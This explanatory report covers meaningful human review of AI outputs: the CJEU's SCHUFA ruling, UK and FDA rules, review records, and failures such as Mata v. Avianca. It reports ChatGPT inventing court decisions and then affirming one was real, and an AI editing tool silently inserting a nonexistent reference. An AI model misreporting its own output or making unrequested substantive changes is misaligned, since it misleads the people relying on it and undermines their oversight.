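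The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's ability to repay debts. SCHUFA produced the score and a bank decided whether to lend. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the reading that only the bank's decision counted, which would have made the score a preparatory step outside Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

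Putting a person at the end of the process is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. The reviewer has to be able to reach a different result, and to do so when the case calls for it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even if the organisation met all the AI Act's oversight duties.

The ruling doesn't set a permitted rate of agreement with the AI. Since a high rate can have innocent causes, how often the reviewer catches planted errors would be better evidence that they make a real contribution.

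The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Freshfields, another law firm, expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, provided people can contest them and get a person to intervene. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long advised that a reviewer's involvement must be more than token. The reviewer should weigh the recommendation against all the available information, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it.

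### Whether a doctor can check the basis

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in its guidance that the software explain in plain language which data and logic it used, how well it has performed in tests and what relevant patient information is missing.

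A recommendation to change a drug would therefore need to come with the test results and the medical guideline behind it; a risk score alone would not be enough. This is close to the earlier advice on showing source material, but the condition requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The physicians in the study by Verma and colleagues mostly relied on the AI summary alone, although it had references. Software can therefore meet the FDA's condition even if its users seldom look at the basis, and the hospital still has to find out whether they do.

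### Three failures

The best-known failure to check AI output in a court filing occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. A lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. A colleague signed the filing without reading the decisions. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, but the two lawyers at first stood by them. In 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm.

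The check failed twice in that case. The first lawyer asked the system that had made the error to confirm its own output, and the second treated his colleague's work as already checked. Either lawyer would have found the error by looking up each decision in a legal database.

Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports two more cases. In one, Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* contained more than half a dozen quotations that were invented or attributed to the wrong person, apparently by AI tools. The New York Times found them after publication, and Rosenbaum publicly acknowledged the errors. He had disclosed his use of AI in the book, but someone still needed to compare each quotation with a recording or a published original before the book went to print.

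The third case was a near miss. Maxim Topaz, who leads a healthcare AI team at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper's grammar and formatting. The tool added a reference to a study that does not exist. Topaz didn't notice, and the journal questioned the reference a few weeks after he submitted the paper. As the author, he had to answer for it, and he told Bove that he felt "deeply embarrassed". Writers expect only cosmetic changes at this stage, but an ordinary word-for-word comparison with his draft would have shown the new reference.

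Topaz and his colleagues then audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 invented references in nearly 3,000 of them. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Not all of these references came from AI, but the rise followed the spread of AI tools. In law, the analyst Damien Charlotin has catalogued 1,459 decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content. He used to find two or three a month, and by May 2026 he was finding about five a day, though some of the increase may come from courts looking harder.

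Scientific papers have named authors and lawyers sign their filings, yet these errors still got through. There might have been more without the names, but a name is not a sufficient safeguard. One reason may be that authors rarely face consequences. At the time of the audit, journals had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Retraction may be too harsh a response to a single false reference, but authors face no consequences at all for errors that nobody discovers.

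### The record to keep

An organisation needs a record of the review to work out who could have prevented an error. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams would offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include who the reviewer was, what they had the authority to decide, when they had to step in and where they could send a problem.

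For each output, the record can be short. This is how it might look for the revenue figure from the earlier example, where the AI had left out businesses the company sold during the year:

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Output and model version | €412.6 million; model 3.2, instructions of 4 November | Which other outputs may have the same fault |
| Source shown | Annual report, page 47; reviewer also opened the note on businesses sold | Whether the reviewer had the evidence |
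| Decision | Edited | Whether anyone approved the output |
| Changes | 412.6 changed to 431.5 | Who introduced an error, the AI or the reviewer |
| Reason | Value did not fit the definition | What to correct in the instructions |
| Reviewer | Name and role | Whether the reviewer had the competence and authority |
| Time | Opened 10:14, decided 10:17 | Whether a check was feasible, and whether AI changed the text afterwards |
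| Conditions | 35 outputs waiting; all sources opened | Whether the workload or the software got in the way |

Software can fill in most of the record, so the reviewer only has to make the decision, enter any correction and pick a reason. The record should identify the exact version of each source, because a patient's file or a web page may later change. For confidential material, a link to that version is usually better than another copy.

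Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, deployers will have to keep their systems' logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Those logs may show what the system produced but not why the reviewer accepted it, so the organisation has to record the reviewer's reasons itself. Six months may also be too short if errors tend to surface later, as they can in medical records and company accounts.

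Managers can use the same record to monitor staff. Time stamps that show an impossible workload also let managers rank reviewers by speed, which is a poor measure of care. If managers use the times to discipline people, reviewers have a reason to leave a page open longer without reading it, which makes the record less accurate.

An organisation can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what the records are for and telling reviewers. It can use team totals for routine monitoring and open an individual's records only after a serious error or a complaint. It should also limit who can see names and set a date for deleting them. If the employer uses another AI system to evaluate reviewers from these records, that system may be high-risk under the AI Act. If it is, the employer will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

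Reviewers should be able to see and add to their own records. A note that a source would not open, or that a manager asked for 200 approvals by noon, gives an investigator a reason to look beyond the person who clicked "accept".
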